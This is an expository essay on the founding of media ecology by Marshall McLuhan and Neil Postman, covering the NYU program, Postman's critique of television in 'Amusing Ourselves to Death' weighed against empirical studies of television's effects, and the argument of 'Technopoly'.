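# Marshall McLuhan, Neil Postman and the founding of media ecology

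## What did Postman take from McLuhan, and how did media ecology become a field?

Media ecology studies communication media as environments that shape how people think, feel and organize their societies. It took form in Toronto and New York in the 1960s, shaped mainly by Marshall McLuhan and Neil Postman. McLuhan (1911–1980) taught English literature at the University of Toronto and became the best-known media theorist of his time with *The Gutenberg Galaxy* (1962) and *Understanding Media* (1964). Postman (1931–2003) came to the subject from teaching English. At New York University, he gave the field its public name and built a graduate program around it. He reached a much wider readership with *Amusing Ourselves to Death* (1985), an attack on what television had done to public argument, and *Technopoly* (1992), about a culture in which technology no longer has any visible rival.

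### McLuhan's question

McLuhan used "medium" for any human invention that extends a human ability, so speech, clocks and light bulbs count along with newspapers and television. He meant by his most famous sentence, "the medium is the message", that a medium's lasting effect comes far more from its form and the habits it brings than from its content. His son Eric, who worked with him, gave the example of television in the St. Louis Beacon's *Take Five* (2009), saying that it broke the family circle into a semicircle. The family faces the set whatever is on. Because of such claims, critics have accused both McLuhan and Postman of technological determinism, the view that technology causes social change largely by itself.

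McLuhan used "extension" to mean a technology that enlarges a human faculty and also numbs or displaces it. A car carries its driver much farther than legs could, but people who drive everywhere walk less, and eventually they stop noticing that they do, or that nobody can reach their town's shops on foot. In *Understanding Media*, McLuhan argued that the nervous system, overloaded by the amplified faculty, protects itself by shutting off awareness of it. This physiological explanation of the numbness is the weakest part of the idea. The displacement is easier to observe, and later work in media ecology relies mostly on that.

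Numbness helps to explain why McLuhan thought of media as environments that people fail to notice. Strate (2004), in *A Media Ecology Review*, quotes him as writing that television is "environmental and imperceptible, like all environments". Viewers notice the content, which is usually an older medium such as a movie, and overlook the new environment. People who refuse to use a medium still live in the environment it creates. *Media ecological orientations to philosophy and philosophical problems* (2017), the introduction to a journal's special issue, gives the example that nobody can be illiterate in a wholly oral culture, because being unable to read becomes a deficiency only once writing is the general condition.

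Postman first met McLuhan's ideas in the mid-1950s, as a graduate student at Teachers College, Columbia. He described the occasion in an interview for a 1995 CD-ROM about McLuhan, which the website *Full-Stack Media Ecology* has transcribed. His professor, Louis Forsdale, had invited McLuhan, then an obscure English professor in Toronto, to lecture. McLuhan talked with an unlit cigar in his mouth and made one dramatic claim after another, hardly explaining them and never stopping to defend them. Many of the students were confused, but Postman and his friend Charles Weingartner, later his co-author, loved it.

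In the same interview Postman said he could not have written any of his books without McLuhan. He said he took from McLuhan the question of whether the form of a medium affects people's social relations, political ideas, habits of mind and the balance of their senses. He called McLuhan's answers sometimes interesting, perhaps irresponsible, and "sometimes just wrong". For instance, he rejected the distinction between "hot" media, which supply plenty of information, and "cool" media, which leave the audience to fill in the gaps. McLuhan classed print as hot, and Postman could not see why, since a page of type gives the senses almost nothing.

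Postman took the range of his subject from McLuhan, but much of his method came from Alfred Korzybski, a Polish-born thinker he never met. Korzybski had founded general semantics, a discipline concerned with how the structure of language governs what its speakers perceive and how they react. In a lecture printed in the Institute of General Semantics' *General Semantics in an Age of Mass Media* (1974), Postman praised Korzybski for treating language as an environment but complained that he had stopped at language. Korzybski had pointed out that modern arithmetic depends on place value, because nobody can multiply 683 by 746 in Roman numerals. Postman agreed, but added that place value in turn depends on pencil and paper. Anyone who tries to multiply 64 by 27 without them will probably end up writing imaginary digits in the air. He told the audience that media ecology was "General Semantics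 writ large" because it applied Korzybski's analysis of language to every medium that extends or transforms the senses.

### A definition, and several claims to the name

Postman introduced the term "media ecology" in a 1968 address to the National Council of Teachers of English, published in 1970. "I am not inventing it," he said of the field. "I am only naming it." He defined it as "the study of media as environments". In the longer passage reprinted in the Media Ecology Association's *What Is Media Ecology?*, he describes an environment as a complex message system that imposes certain ways of thinking, feeling and behaving on the people inside it. The rules are mostly explicit in a courtroom or a classroom, but half hidden with books, radio or television, because people assume they are dealing with a machine, and the media ecologist's job is to make those rules explicit.

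He later explained the word through a biological metaphor. In a Petri dish, the medium is the substance in which a culture of bacteria grows. Postman told an audience in 2000 that replacing "substance" with "technology" gives the basic principle of the field: "A medium is a technology within which a culture grows." Kenyon (2005) quotes the passage at length in *media ecology*. The pun on "culture" matters because the jelly in the dish feeds the bacteria and determines which of them will thrive, unlike a tool that they could pick up and put down.

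Who coined the term "media ecology" is less clear, and the people involved remembered it differently. Eric McLuhan told the St. Louis Beacon that he and his father came up with the idea in 1967–68, the year they taught at Fordham University in New York, when ecology was new and fashionable. A year after that interview, he said that he had invented the term himself and that Postman had taken it up. *Media ecological orientations to philosophy and philosophical problems* traces the phrase to a 1967 discussion among Postman and both McLuhans. Terence Moran (2023), Postman's doctoral student and later his colleague, says the name came out of meetings he had with Postman and Christine Nystrom in the late 1960s.

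Postman said that Marshall McLuhan had suggested the term "media ecology" and had used it in a letter to the writer and diplomat Clare Boothe Luce. Strate quotes the letter, in which McLuhan wrote that restricting the use of television should surely be part of "a media ecology program". But the published letters appear in chronological order and this one is near the end of the volume, so McLuhan probably wrote it in the 1970s, too late to have inspired a name that Postman was using in 1968. Postman may have remembered an old conversation and mistakenly linked it to this letter.

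The accounts can all be true if the phrase came up in conversation in 1967 and nobody wrote down who said it first. Postman's 1968 address is the earliest dated use in any of them, and the definition came from him.

### The New York University program

Besides a name and a definition, media ecology needed courses, students and degrees to become a field, and New York University acquired them partly by accident. Charles Siepmann, who had worked in radio at the BBC and on media policy for the US Federal Communications Commission, founded a communication department in the university's School of Education in 1946. He retired in 1967 according to Moran (2017), in *Foundations of media ecology*, or in 1968 according to NYU Steinhardt, as the school is now called. The university then moved the film, radio and television courses to its new School of the Arts and left Postman to see the remaining theory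 students through to their degrees.

Postman asked Moran to help him save some of Siepmann's courses, among them The Languages of Communication and The Mass Mind and Propaganda. They included these in a new program called Language and Communication, which opened in the 1967–68 academic year. The program combined linguistics, semantics and communication, but according to Moran it never found a clear direction. After its leading linguist left, Postman and Moran started again, with help from Weingartner and from Nystrom, then a doctoral student in English education and the program's only teaching fellow. The new master's program, Media Ecology: Studies in Communication, won approval in January 1970. New York State approved the doctorate in May 1971, and the founders waited to see whether anyone would enroll.

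Twenty-three doctoral students enrolled, nineteen men and four women, most of whom held full-time jobs. Thirteen finished. The program held its first conference in 1972, when about 33 faculty, students and friends spent a weekend at a retreat in the Catskill Mountains without telephone or television.

Nystrom's dissertation, *Towards a Science of Media Ecology* (1973), was the first major attempt to set the field out formally. She wrote that media ecologists knew they were interested in how media and techniques interact with human feeling, thought, value and behavior, but had no coherent framework for organizing their questions. She called the field a "preparadigmatic science", drawing on the historian of science Thomas Kuhn's idea that a mature science works within a shared model. Postman expressed a similar view that year in a keynote address to the Speech Communication Association, the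 discipline's main American body. He described the program as a "foolhardy, presumptuous, and exhilarating effort", as quoted in the Media Ecology Association's *25th Anniversary of the MEA* (2023), and called its method context analysis.

Postman's 1974 lecture illustrated context analysis by comparing how strangers talk in elevators and on airplanes. Two strangers in an apartment-house elevator may remark on the weather, but there will be trouble if one asks whether the other is visiting for business or pleasure. Strangers on airplanes ask each other the same question and get long answers. Postman explained the difference by the structure of the two settings: how long people stay in them, how much room they have, whether they sit or stand, and whether there is time for distinct roles to develop. Passengers seated together for two hours can have a conversation, which people standing in an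 elevator for half a minute cannot do beyond neutral remarks. The analyst works out these "biases" for a setting or a technology and infers from them what kind of message it will permit.

The idea is appealing, but Postman offered little way to test it. He told the audience that people who stand together become more egalitarian than people who sit, but cited no study. The elevator example also shows how broad he had made the subject. Sternberg (2002), in *The Yin and Yang of Media Ecology*, follows the media scholar Joshua Meyrowitz in distinguishing two traditions within the field: "medium theory", on the cultural environments that different media create, and "situationism", on how social settings shape behavior. McLuhan is the obvious ancestor of medium theory, but the interest in elevators and classrooms owes much less to him.

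Media ecology did not develop the shared model that Nystrom hoped for, and Postman stopped wanting one. In an essay collected in his book *Conscientious Objections* (1988, p. 17), he argued that students of society should tell stories that help people live, and accepted that most of them would produce "piles of junk". He thought the alternative was a shriveled pseudo-science that only produced doctorates.

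Moran counts 178 doctoral graduates of the program by May 2012, 91 men and 87 women, or between four and five a year. Postman chaired 52 of the committees, and Moran and Nystrom chaired 41 each. The last graduate had enrolled in 1983 and took his degree at 91. By then the program had stopped admitting students. Postman died in October 2003, the conferences ended a month later, and in 2006 the university replaced the doctorate with one in Media, Culture and Communication. The whole department took that name in 2008. Moran thinks his colleagues retreated to "the safe harbours of traditional academic conventions". Marita Sturken, a professor who later chaired the department, told NYU Steinhardt that they wanted both to honor Postman's legacy and to reinvent media studies.

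The field survived because it already had a second institutional base, the Media Ecology Association. Five of Postman's former students founded it at Fordham on September 4, 1998: Lance Strate, Casey Man Kong Lum, Paul Levinson, Thomas Gencarelli and Susan Barnes. The association's *Goals of the MEA* lists among its aims supporting scholarship, building a professional network and bringing media ecology into teaching at every level. Strate was president until 2009. The association publishes a quarterly journal, *Explorations in Media Ecology*, gives awards, and sends panels to the large communication conferences. It held its first convention at Fordham in 2000 and has met yearly since. The program of its anniversary convention, *Cultivating Community* (2024), covers four days at Daemen University in New York State. Mike Plugh, president in 2023, said the association's membership was spreading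 rapidly beyond North America.

### Probes and verdicts

From the start, the program departed from McLuhan on one point, his refusal to offer conclusions. When he visited New York University in October 1977 to receive an award, a student at a seminar asked him to sum up his main conclusions, and he declined to give any. "My statements are probes," he answered, according to Moran. He made them to see what response they would get, and did not want anyone to accept them uncritically. This approach is generous to an audience, but it also makes McLuhan very hard to refute, since a probe can be false and still draw a useful response.

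Postman wanted the study of media to reach moral conclusions. *Firstlook on McLuhan and Postman* (2006) quotes him as saying that he saw no point in studying media outside "a moral or ethical context". In his 2000 keynote to the new association, he recalled that the founders in New York had been "a group of moralists" from the beginning, and that McLuhan had disapproved. McLuhan had reminded him several times of the end of *John Brown's Body*, Stephen Vincent Benét's long poem of the American Civil War, where the poet advises readers to call the industrial age neither blessed nor cursed and to say only that it is here. McLuhan's reason was that someone preoccupied with whether a medium is good will be distracted from finding out how it works. Postman was not persuaded, and proposed judging a medium by how far it serves rational thought, democratic processes, access to meaningful information,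 and people's moral sense or capacity for goodness.

Postman perhaps exaggerated his disagreement with McLuhan. When asked on television in 1977 what media ecology was, McLuhan said it meant arranging media so that they help each other rather than cancel each other out. As an example, he said that radio helps literacy more than television does. Strate rightly reads this as a more practical conception of the field than Postman's. McLuhan was also judging what is worth protecting when he spoke of arranging media to help literacy, and when he told Clare Boothe Luce that limits on television belong in the program. Postman's definition was never neutral either. In 1970 it already included the question of whether media help or hinder "our chances of survival", and he liked the word "ecology" partly because environments can be healthy or toxic.

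I think McLuhan and Postman differed over when to judge media. McLuhan wanted to finish describing them first, and in practice he rarely got to judging them. Postman thought description without judgment was pointless.

McLuhan's warning still has some force, because a critic who starts with a verdict tends to collect evidence that supports it, and *Amusing Ourselves to Death* states its verdict in its title.

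### Is the ecology only a metaphor?

Niall Stephens, a communication scholar at Framingham State University in Massachusetts, later criticized the name "media ecology". In *Toward a More Substantive Media Ecology* (2014), he argues that Postman took a word for living systems, applied it by analogy to people and their tools, and left the living systems out. Richard Maxwell and Toby Miller had blamed McLuhan for this habit, which they think hides the environmental damage done by making, running and discarding electronic equipment. Stephens blames Postman instead. In his reading, McLuhan tied meaning to physical things by insisting that message and medium are inseparable, and Postman separated them. Postman did so most plainly in the 2000 keynote, where he said that human beings live in two kinds of environment, a natural one of "air, trees, rivers and caterpillars" and a media environment of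 language, numbers, images and machinery.

Stephens traces the split to Korzybski, who compared language to a map and reality to the territory. In this view, a new medium first changes what people think, and affects the physical world only through what those people then do. But equipment also acts on the physical world directly. Stephens adds that Postman ranked the two worlds, writing in 1969 that the most immediate danger to survival was a polluted "semantic environment". The same outlook, Stephens says, cut each person off from his surroundings. Postman and Weingartner had reversed John Donne's line to say that each man is an island.

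Strate, who studied under Postman, has answered that the ecology in media ecology is not a metaphor. In an interview published as *What Is Media Ecology?* he says that "media" and "environments" are technically synonyms, and elsewhere he has written of a "single, indivisible ecology" that people share with the rest of existence. But Strate and Lum have conceded that most of their colleagues treat the ecology in the name as "at best a metaphor", and Stephens points out that Strate himself slips back into describing media as separating people from their environment.

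Postman's own examples are a better defense. In the 1974 lecture, the pencil, the paper, the length of the elevator ride and the position of people's bodies all affect what happens before anyone speaks, and it would be odd to assign them to a world of words separate from the world of things. In the keynote that Stephens quotes against him, Postman also traces "ecology" to its Greek root, meaning household, and concludes that "we need to keep our planetary household in order", in a passage preserved by Kenyon. So the framework does not have to divide people from their surroundings, even if Postman often wrote as though it did.

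Environmental destruction was never central to Postman's work or to that of his successors, and this omission is harder to excuse. His definition of media ecology leaves room for studying the electricity and metal that a television network consumes, but his books offer very little help with it.

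## Did television damage public argument, as Postman said?

In *Amusing Ourselves to Death* (1985), Postman argued that television had made American public argument trivial and incoherent, and that better programs would not repair it. He thought junk entertainment was the best thing on television, and that the medium did its harm when it took on news, politics, religion or education (pp. 16, 159). The book's subject is how people decide in public what is true, which Postman tried to explain by the form of each medium.

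Postman's simplest example is the smoke signal. Nobody could do philosophy with it, because puffs of smoke are too crude for complex ideas, and the philosopher would run out of wood or blankets before reaching a second axiom (p. 7). Postman argued that every medium makes some kinds of statement easy and others hard, and that what is easy to say becomes the important content of a culture. He thought McLuhan's "the medium is the message" needed amending, since a message is a definite statement and a medium makes none. Postman preferred to call a medium a metaphor, because it suggests what the world is like without stating it (p. 10). A clock, for example, suggests that time is a row of equal units, whatever hour it shows.

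Standards of proof depend on media too. Postman describes a doctoral examination at which the candidate had cited a remark made to him at the Roosevelt Hotel and had named two witnesses. Four of the five examiners wanted a book or article instead. The candidate pointed out that they would probably not check any of his three hundred printed references either (pp. 20–21). They trusted those references because they were in print. Postman still thought print's standards were better than television's, and that Americans were giving them up.

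### Print and the telegraph

Postman's main example of argument in a print culture is the series of debates between Abraham Lincoln and Stephen Douglas in Illinois in 1858. At the first, Douglas spoke for an hour, Lincoln replied for an hour and a half, and Douglas had another half hour. This was short for them. In Peoria four years earlier, Douglas had spoken for three hours, and Lincoln then suggested that the audience go home for dinner and come back for four more hours (p. 44). Both men wrote their speeches in advance, and their sentences had the clauses and qualifications of written prose. Postman valued such prose because a written sentence nearly always asserts something, so a reader can ask whether it is true and whether it agrees with the sentence before. He argued that people who learn to argue by reading will expect a speaker's claims to meet the same tests (pp. 49–51).

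The telegraph began to undo this. Until the 1840s, news traveled no faster than a train, at about 35 miles an hour. After Samuel Morse opened his line in 1844, newspapers could print reports from anywhere, and they began to compete on distance and speed. Postman says this filled them with facts unconnected to each other or to their readers' lives. He calls the relation between what people learn and what they can do about it the "information–action ratio" (p. 68). He asks his readers what they plan to do about the Middle East, inflation or the persecution of the Baha'is in Iran, and answers that they plan to do nothing. He says they can vote every few years, or give an opinion to a pollster, who turns it into more news.

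Photography arrived at almost the same time and made distant events feel familiar. But a photograph shows one particular man or tree and contains no claim that anyone could refute (pp. 72–73).

The information–action ratio is a good name for a common experience, but Postman never measured it, and his own best example counts against it. To follow the first debate, the audience had to know about the Supreme Court's Dred Scott decision and Douglas's quarrel with President Buchanan (p. 46). Few of them could do more about this news from Washington than vote. Postman also says that the telegraph changed newspapers within months (p. 66), so his ideal audience had been living with the change for fourteen years. He answers that the habits of a print culture took decades to fade (p. 76), which may be true but makes the damage very hard to date. He also acknowledges that the penny papers were already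 full of crime and sex in the 1830s, before the telegraph.

### Television and "Now . . . this"

Television combined the telegraph's speed with the photograph's images and brought both into the home. Postman objected that it presented every subject as entertainment, not that it was entertaining (p. 87). He tested this on a case that looked favorable to television, ABC's eighty-minute discussion in November 1983 after *The Day After*, a film about nuclear war. ABC ran no commercials during the discussion and played no music, and the six guests included Henry Kissinger, Elie Wiesel and Carl Sagan. They spoke in turn for about five minutes each and hardly responded to one another. Postman thought Sagan's case for a nuclear freeze was the most coherent statement, but that it contained at least two questionable assumptions, which nobody examined. In his view, stopping to think or asking what someone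 meant would have slowed the show (pp. 88–91).

Newscasters used the phrase "Now . . . this" to move from one item to the next. The average story lasted 45 seconds. A newscaster could report a general's opinion that nuclear war was inevitable and then promise to be right back after a word from Burger King (pp. 103–105). Postman thought viewers who watched this every night would stop expecting one statement to bear on another.

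Postman found the same pattern in religion and politics. He watched 42 hours of religious television and concluded that the preacher had become the star and God a supporting player (pp. 116–117). He blamed the setting more than the preachers, since people cannot easily treat a living room as sacred when they can switch to a hockey game. He had also played a small part in Ramsey Clark's Senate campaign in New York. Clark wrote careful position papers on everything from race relations to nuclear power, while his opponent, Jacob Javits, ran thirty-second commercials that showed him as experienced and virtuous. Javits won easily (pp. 129–130). A single election is weak evidence for Postman's argument, particularly because Javits was the sitting senator.

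Postman offered more evidence in his chapter on schooling. He argued that *Sesame Street* teaches children to love school only if school is like *Sesame Street* (p. 143). He said educational television must require no earlier knowledge, never perplex the viewer, and avoid sustained explanation. He also cited experiments on what people remember (pp. 151–152). In one, 51 percent of viewers could not recall a single item a few minutes after a television news program, but this figure is hard to interpret without a matching one for newspaper readers. In a more useful experiment, students received the same news by television, radio or print, and those who read it did better on names and numbers.

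### Why Huxley and not Orwell

The book opens by comparing George Orwell's *1984*, in which the state controls people by inflicting pain and hiding the truth, with Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, in which it controls them with pleasure. Orwell feared that governments would ban books, while Huxley feared that nobody would want to read one (p. xix). Postman thought Orwell had described the Soviet Union well but Huxley was the better guide to the United States, where people would give up serious argument without being forced to. Americans know how to resist a censor, but they have no such practice in resisting amusement and nobody in particular to resist. He called the banning of school books "trivial" next to television, which "does not ban books, it simply displaces them" (pp. 140–141).

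This turned McLuhan's claim about media into a claim about political freedom. A free press protects the public by exposing lies, but only if people care when a politician contradicts himself. Postman's evidence that they had stopped caring was a *New York Times* report from February 1983, which said that President Reagan's misstatements were getting less attention. He argued that people notice a contradiction only when they consider two statements together in one context, and that television had accustomed them to fragments (pp. 108–110). The argument is ingenious, but Postman treated the public's loss of interest as a fact, while the report gave it as the view of White House officials, who had an interest in believing it.

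### The charge of determinism

Raymond Williams, a Welsh critic and historian of culture, had attacked this kind of reasoning in McLuhan's work eleven years earlier, in *Television: Technology and Cultural Form* (1974). Williams argued that governments and companies had developed broadcasting for their own purposes, and that decisions about who would own and pay for it had shaped what it became. If a medium had the same effects regardless of who controlled it or what it carried, he argued, those decisions would not matter and there would be nothing left to argue about politically. Williams accepted that technologies set limits and exert pressures, but denied that they produce a society by themselves.

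Media ecologists usually reply that their determinism is "soft", meaning that a medium favors some outcomes without fixing them. They do not always keep to this position. Strate quotes Paul Levinson, a founder of the Media Ecology Association, on what McLuhan made it possible to study. In a single sentence, Levinson combines the soft claim that media make the course of history "possible" with the fully determinist claim that they "determine the thoughts and actions of people and society".

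Postman's claims also varied in strength. He wrote that "form will determine the nature of content" (p. 42), and that to introduce the high-speed transmission of images is to "make a cultural revolution" (p. 157). But he also wrote that a new medium works by "encouraging certain uses of the intellect" (p. 27), and that coherent talk on television is possible, though few people will choose to watch it (pp. 91–92). Near the end, he wrote that no medium is excessively dangerous if its users understand its dangers (p. 161), which would make no sense if the medium alone determined its effects.

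Postman's most important concession was that television had much smaller effects in some other countries. He distinguished a technology, which is only a machine, from a medium, which is the social environment that the machine creates. Where there was one channel, no advertising and mostly people talking, he said, television was "an entirely different medium" (p. 85). But the differences he lists are largely matters of money, ownership and regulation, which is what Williams had said mattered. Postman contradicted this concession elsewhere by denying that control of the networks mattered much. If the professors at a leading school of communication took over all three, he wrote, viewers would hardly notice (p. 140).

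Joli Jensen, an American media scholar, made a different criticism in *Redeeming Modernity* (1990), which discusses Postman among other critics of the media. She argued that such writers are unhappy with modern life in general, with its commerce, mass politics and loss of shared tradition, and that they blame the media for it. They therefore portray the media as an outside force that has corrupted a healthier society. Her description fits Postman's writing about early America and his image of television as pollution in a river (pp. 27–28). It does not prove him wrong, since a discontented critic may still have found a real cause. Testing his claim would require comparing similar places with and without television.

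### What happened where television came early

The spread of television in the United States made such a comparison possible. In *Television and Voter Turnout*, the economist Gentzkow (2006) used the gap of more than ten years between the first and last cities to get stations. Big, rich cities came first, so the timing was not random. But the Second World War interrupted construction, and from 1948 to 1952 the federal regulator stopped issuing licenses because of interference between stations. Signals from the early cities also reached small rural counties that had done nothing to attract them. Gentzkow compared 3,081 counties over the elections from 1940 to 1972, allowing for differences in their populations and for regional trends.

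Gentzkow found that television lowered turnout in midterm congressional elections by about 2 percent per decade after its arrival, enough to account for half of the fall in midterm turnout since the 1950s. In presidential years the estimate accounts for about a quarter of the fall, but it is not statistically distinguishable from zero. There is some dispute about the size of the national decline. He notes that the political scientists McDonald and Popkin recalculated the number of eligible voters and found no downward trend after 1972, though the sharp drop between 1960 and 1972 remained.

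Gentzkow's explanation is that people gave up sources with more political news. Newspaper reading and radio listening fell sharply when television arrived. In a 1952 national survey of 1,899 people, respondents in counties with television were less able to name the candidates, especially for Congress. He also reasoned that a station whose area covers many congressional districts can give little coverage to any one race. The effect on midterm turnout was larger in such areas, but the survey answers showed no clear pattern like this.

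This is good evidence for Postman's claim that television displaces print, but much weaker evidence for his account of why that matters. Gentzkow's explanation requires only that people spent less time with local political news, not that images are hostile to reason. His study compares counties with and without television, so it cannot separate the effect of the medium from the effect of the programs that American networks chose to broadcast. He also cites research by Strömberg showing that radio had raised turnout in elections for governor in the 1930s. Radio carried more political coverage than television, and people could listen while they read a newspaper. Turnout also doesn't measure how well people argue, and Postman himself called voting "the next to last refuge of the politically impotent" (p. 69).

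Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro used the same staggered arrival in *Preschool Television Viewing and Adolescent Test Scores* (2008). They took 1965 test scores from a large survey of American schools and compared pupils whose areas had received television at different points in their early childhood. An extra year of television before school raised average scores by about 0.02 standard deviations, a tiny amount, and they could rule out a loss of more than about 0.03. The gains in reading and general knowledge were largest for children whose families did not mainly speak English at home and for those whose mothers had not finished high school. Television may have exposed these children to more English than whatever it replaced.

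Postman said that his argument did not require any change in people's mental capacities (p. 27), so this result does not refute it. But the result is awkward for his chapter on schooling, where he says that television competes with the school curriculum and "damn near obliterates it" (p. 146), because children who grew up with television did no worse on the tests that schools set. This study too compares television with no television, and the programs were those of the 1940s and 1950s, long before *Sesame Street*.

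A third study comes closer to separating the effects of programs from those of the medium. In *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (2019), Ruben Durante, Paolo Pinotti and Andrea Tesei examined the spread of Silvio Berlusconi's commercial network, Mediaset, across Italy in the early 1980s. Italians already had state television, so getting Mediaset early changed what they could watch rather than whether they had television. At the time, Mediaset showed almost nothing but entertainment. In 1994, when Berlusconi first ran for office, his party did about one percentage point better where the network had arrived early, and the advantage lasted through five elections. People who had watched Mediaset as children also did worse on literacy and numeracy tests as adults and took less part in civic life.

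The Italian finding supports Postman's book less than it first appears to. Postman insisted that junk television is harmless and only serious television is dangerous, but in Italy the harm came from junk television. The medium itself can't explain the difference between the two groups of towns, since both had television.

News programming also matters. *The Fox News effect* (DellaVigna and Kaplan, 2007) studied the arrival of the conservative channel Fox News in American towns in the late 1990s. Where cable companies carried it, the Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 points more from one election to the next than in towns without it. The paper estimates that the channel persuaded between 3 and 28 percent of its viewers to vote Republican, depending on how the audience was measured. Gentzkow reports that the study also found signs that turnout rose where Fox News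 became available, whereas television's arrival had reduced turnout in the 1950s. New programs on a medium that everyone already had were enough to change votes, so it does matter who runs the networks.

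## What is a technopoly, and what is wrong with technocratic thinking?

In *Amusing Ourselves to Death*, Postman criticized one medium, television. Seven years later, in *Technopoly*, Postman (1992) extended his criticism to technology in general, including tools that few people would call media, such as school grades, opinion polls and standardized forms. He described a technopoly as a culture that looks to technology for authority, satisfaction and orders (p. 71). He objected most to technocratic thinking, the belief that measurement, calculation and expertise can settle what is worth doing as well as how to do it.

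### Three kinds of culture

Postman classified cultures by how much authority their tools have, not by how many they own (pp. 22–25). In a tool-using culture, people invent tools to solve physical problems or to serve religion, art and ritual, and their beliefs limit how the tools may be used. In the twelfth century, for example, Pope Innocent II forbade the use of the crossbow against Christians. Medieval Europe had many mills and machines, but it was still a tool-using culture because theology remained the final authority. Postman admitted that the category is imprecise. The stirrup, for instance, changed feudal society by letting Frankish soldiers fight on horseback in the eighth century, which made knights more powerful (pp. 26–27).

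In a technocracy, tools "bid to become the culture" and threaten to displace tradition (p. 28). Postman thought European astronomers, most of them devout, had prepared the way by separating what is true about nature from what is good. Francis Bacon then argued that the purpose of science was to improve human life (pp. 31–36). The first real technocracy was England in the late eighteenth century, and over the next hundred years people came to think that they should invent whatever they could (pp. 40–42). But older beliefs still had force. Mark Twain lovingly listed the spindles and looms in the cotton mills of Natchez, but he also wrote novels that honored loyalty, family and the wisdom of the old (pp. 46–47).

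In a technopoly, traditional beliefs no longer compete with technological ones. They become "invisible and therefore irrelevant" without being banned, because words like "truth", "privacy" and "intelligence" have taken on meanings that suit technology (p. 48). Postman thought the United States was the only technopoly so far, and he gave four reasons (pp. 52–55). Americans distrusted limits and assumed that new things were better. American industrialists were unusually quick to exploit inventions. The inventions worked so well that people replaced old habits with technical ones, such as prayer with penicillin. Finally, thinkers from Darwin to Freud had weakened people's confidence in their inherited beliefs, while airplanes and antibiotics plainly worked.

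### Why 1910?

Postman conceded that any starting date for technopoly was arbitrary (p. 49). He considered the Scopes trial of 1925, over the teaching of evolution in Tennessee, but rejected it because it was about science and faith, and he wanted an event that showed faith in technology. He chose a dispute over railroad freight rates in the fall of 1910, partly for the pun on "fall" (p. 50).

That fall, railroads in the Northeast asked the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal regulator, to let them charge more to cover higher wages. Louis Brandeis, representing a trade association opposed to the increase, replied that they could pay the higher wages and still cut costs by running more efficiently. His witnesses, mostly engineers and managers, recommended "scientific management", the system of Frederick W. Taylor. Taylor timed and analyzed industrial jobs, then replaced the workers'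 own rules of thumb with fixed procedures. The commission turned the railroads down, mostly because it thought they were already making enough money. But the hearings made Taylor famous, and people soon tried to apply his system to the armed forces, the law, the church, schools and the home (pp. 50–51).

Postman found the first explicit statement of technopoly's assumptions in Taylor's *The Principles of Scientific Management* (1911). These assumptions are that efficiency is the main, and perhaps only, goal of human work and thought, that calculation is always better than human judgment, which is lax and ambiguous, and that subjectivity gets in the way of clear thinking. They also include the beliefs that what cannot be measured either does not exist or has no value, and that experts should run the affairs of citizens (p. 51).

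Taylor meant his system only for industry, as Postman acknowledges, and hoped it would bring workers higher wages and shorter hours. Postman's list therefore partly describes how other people interpreted Taylor's ideas. The methods were much older than 1910. In a later chapter, Postman traces modern management to the military academy at West Point, where Sylvanus Thayer introduced numerical marks and constant written reports from 1817. One of Thayer's graduates carried out a time-and-motion study at the Springfield Armory in 1832 (pp. 139–140).

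Postman thought the difference by 1910 was in attitude. Technocracies sometimes treated people as machinery but regarded this as an unfortunate necessity, while Taylor's followers made it a philosophy (p. 52). A single rate hearing, which the regulator decided on other grounds, is weak evidence for so large a change.

### How the filters broke

Technopoly also needed what Postman called information glut, more information than a culture's institutions can sort or give a purpose to. He illustrated it with a trick he played on colleagues who had not yet read the morning's *New York Times*. He told them, for instance, that researchers had found the best way to lose weight was to add three chocolate eclairs a day to a normal diet. About two-thirds of them believed such stories, or at least did not wholly disbelieve them (*Technopoly*, pp. 56–57).

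Postman (1990), in *Informing Ourselves to Death*, a talk to German computer scientists, explained the result by comparing a new deck of cards with a shuffled one. Someone turning over cards from a new deck expects the ten of spades after the nine and is surprised by the three of diamonds, but in a shuffled deck no card is surprising. He thought modern people had no ordered picture of the world, and so no reason to doubt one claim more than another. A simpler explanation is that his colleagues trusted him and the *Times*, and relying on sources that are usually right is a reasonable way to filter information.

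Institutions used to do much of this filtering. A court excludes most hearsay because the law has a theory of what is relevant to a case, and a university leaves astrology out of its catalog because it has a theory of what counts as knowledge. Families, political parties and churches also told people what to ignore. Postman compared these institutions to an immune system, which protects the body by destroying unwanted cells (pp. 72–79). After printing arrived, Europe had more than two hundred years to build such defenses. England, for example, had 34 schools in 1480 and 444 by 1660 (pp. 62–65). Then the telegraph, photography, broadcasting and the computer arrived in quick succession.

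When these institutions fail, a culture turns to technical filters, which generate still more information to manage (p. 72). One of them is bureaucracy. A standardized form leaves out everything about a case that does not fit its boxes, which is sometimes useful. The world's time zones, agreed in 1884, ignored the sun's exact position over each town and made railroads much easier to run (pp. 84–85). But while a court leaves out evidence for the sake of justice, Postman argued that a bureaucracy has no aim except efficiency. Experts also filter information by ignoring whatever lies outside their field. Postman thought this worked well for rockets and sewers but was "disastrous" in education, law and family life (p. 88). Tests, scores and polls also act as filters by reducing a person or an opinion to something an institution can process.

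The best idea in these chapters is the distinction between filters that serve a purpose and filters that only save effort. The claim that people are overwhelmed by information has much weaker support. Postman counts 260,000 billboards and 11,520 newspapers in the United States (p. 69). These figures show how much information there was, but not whether people could cope with it. Russell Neuman, who studies media audiences, has suggested that ordinary people skim and filter quite skillfully.

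In the German talk, Postman asked whether a lack of information had caused Iraq to invade Kuwait or children to starve in Ethiopia. These were good questions for a conference that promised better information would solve most problems. But *Technopoly* includes a case where more information would have helped. In the chapter on medicine, Postman criticizes doctors who prescribed penicillin without asking whether their patients were hypersensitive to it (p. 104).

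### Invisible technologies and scientism

Postman used the term "invisible technologies" for procedures that shape behavior as machines do but that people rarely question because they don't look like machines. One example is the numerical grade, which he traced to William Farish, a Cambridge tutor who suggested it in 1792 (p. 13). Another is the college course. Postman had taught about two hundred and did not know why each lasted exactly fifteen weeks (p. 138).

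Postman's main example is the intelligence test, where he follows Stephen Jay Gould's *The Mismeasure of Man*. "Intelligence" starts as a word for many different abilities that people approve of. Testers then treat it as the name of a single thing inside the head, like an organ. Because a single thing can have a size, they give it a number and use the numbers to rank people. By this stage, people have forgotten that somebody had to decide what would count as intelligence on the test (pp. 130–131). Schools and employers act on the score, so for their purposes it becomes the person's intelligence (p. 89). Postman overstates when he adds that the score leaves out "everything of importance", since such tests predict school results fairly well. He is more convincing when he says that a prediction of school results is not a measure of a person's mind.

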